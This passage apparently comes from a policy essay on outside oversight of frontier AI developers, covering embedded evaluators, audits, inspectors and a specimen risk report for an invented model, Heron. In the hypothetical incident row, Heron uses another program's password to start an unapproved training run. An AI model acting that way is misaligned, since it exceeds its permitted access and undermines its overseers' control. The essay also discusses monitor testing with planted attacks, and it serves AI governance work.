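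In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. Limited access to staff is a serious loss because employees tell outsiders what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

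Staff also need to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A rule should therefore give conversations with an authorised evaluator the same protection as a report to the state.

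Who pays evaluators is also unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but few small groups could.

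Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. A public letter from evaluators says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Anthropic's critics would have reason to discount a favourable report from Accenture, even if its work is good.

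### Auditors, internal audit and inspectors

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether the developer filed on time. They are too infrequent for questions about the model itself, which an embedded evaluator can investigate directly.

Internal audit is a department that checks the company's own work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which it could work. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest, and may be infeasible for unreleased versions that change quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems check details such as who can open the weights and whether the logs record everything. Audits of governance,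 which cost the least and stay valid the longest, examine who can stop a run and whether warnings reach that person.

The three levels complement each other. A board could have its auditors check access and decision-making regularly, and leave the hardest model tests to outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour this mix under an internal chief auditor. They also cite an estimate that a major model is released about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three models.

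Government inspectors would have the strongest position. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results before and during testing. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement, Anthropic has no legal obligation to keep METR.

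| Who checks | Who pays | Who can refuse access | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The developer | Findings, with redactions the evaluator may be free to dispute |
| Independent auditor, as in Illinois | The developer | Nobody, for material the audit reasonably needs | A redacted report and a summary |
| Internal audit | The developer | Managers, unless the board overrules them | Nothing, unless the board publishes it |
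| Resident inspector | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | Nobody, if the law gives a right of entry | Whatever the law allows |

Governments would have to compete with the companies they inspect to hire inspectors with the necessary expertise. Until they have that expertise, a mixed arrangement may be best, in which the law guarantees access, the regulator chooses the evaluator, and developers pay for the work through a fee. The regulator would also settle disputes about redactions, which developers usually win now.

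### A specimen report

Suppose the developer in the legal example calls its model Heron. On 6 April 2027, staff begin using a version fine-tuned on the company's own code. The IAPS standard calls for an updated report by 20 April, whereas the regulator might have waited until 1 May under a quarterly schedule. The hacking test is an attempt to take over a simulated company network, and all the figures are invented.

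| Entry | What the developer reports | Who sees it | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Fine-tuned checkpoint, in use since 6 April | Public gets the date only | Training logs and the file's digital fingerprint |
| Hacking, safeguards off | Heron succeeds in 14 of 40 runs, the developer's best public model in 4 of 40 | Public | Repeat some of the runs |
| Hacking, safeguards on | Heron succeeds in 2 of 40 runs, the public model in 1 of 40 | Public | Repeat some of the runs |
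| Monitoring | Monitors caught 46 of 50 planted attacks | Regulator | Plant new attacks |
| Internal users | 640 staff; 12 can use a helpful-only version; 5 can copy the weights | Regulator, in the insider annex | Account and access records |
| Incident | On 12 April, Heron used another program's password to start an unapproved training run; staff stopped it after three hours | Public summary; logs to the regulator | Original logs and interviews |
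| Decision | On 16 April, managers kept Heron in use but removed its ability to start training runs; one reviewer objected | Public | The signed approval, the objection and Heron's current permissions |
| Conclusion | The remaining risk is acceptably low | Public | Only the reasoning |

With safeguards on, Heron appears barely more dangerous than the public model, and the difference of one success could easily be luck. With safeguards off, it succeeds more than three times as often. A report that gave only the first comparison would have left out the main reason to worry about theft or about the 12 people who have the helpful-only version.

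Suppose the regulator repeats the "safeguards on" test 20 times and Heron succeeds six times, bringing the total across both sets of runs to eight. If the success rate were the same in both sets, there would be only about a 1.3% chance of at least six of the eight successes falling in the regulator's 20 runs. The developer would have to explain the difference, but the result wouldn't prove that it lied, since it may have used a weaker set-up or an older checkpoint.

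The number of users is easy to check but can be misleading, because one of the 640 accounts might belong to an automated system that runs hundreds of copies of Heron all night. The regulator should compare the number of accounts with the computing power Heron uses.

An incident that the developer did not disclose would be the hardest to find. METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. The regulator would do better to choose a few dates itself and demand every record from those days. It should also prefer documents written before its request. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews.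 Of the three, the existing documents are the least likely to reflect what Anthropic wanted METR to conclude.

These checks are the best answer to the objection that companies will comply only on paper, because a developer can't easily prepare for attacks that the regulator plants without warning, however well it describes its monitoring. A rule also needs consequences for false or missing entries. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over documents, but usually long after staff have finished using the model.

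### Development abroad or in secret

A strict rule might drive a developer to train its models in another country. A government can reduce the advantage of moving by applying the rule to every model of any company that sells AI in its territory, wherever the company trains or uses the model. That would not reach a developer with no sales there, so several governments would need similar rules. Delaney and colleagues designed their standard so that one report would satisfy California, New York and the EU, which also reduces the incentive to move somewhere with less paperwork.

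A developer might instead stay where it is and leave a model out of its reports. In the earlier example of stopping, holding or releasing, a developer preferred an honest release to a secret model only if the regulator had more than a one-in-six chance of finding the model. Doubling the loss on discovery, from 12 to 24, would lower that threshold to one in twelve. Larger penalties would add little if the chance of discovery stayed close to zero, so the rule could also make discovery more likely by requiring an executive to sign a complete list of models in use and letting any employee report an omission without fear of dismissal.
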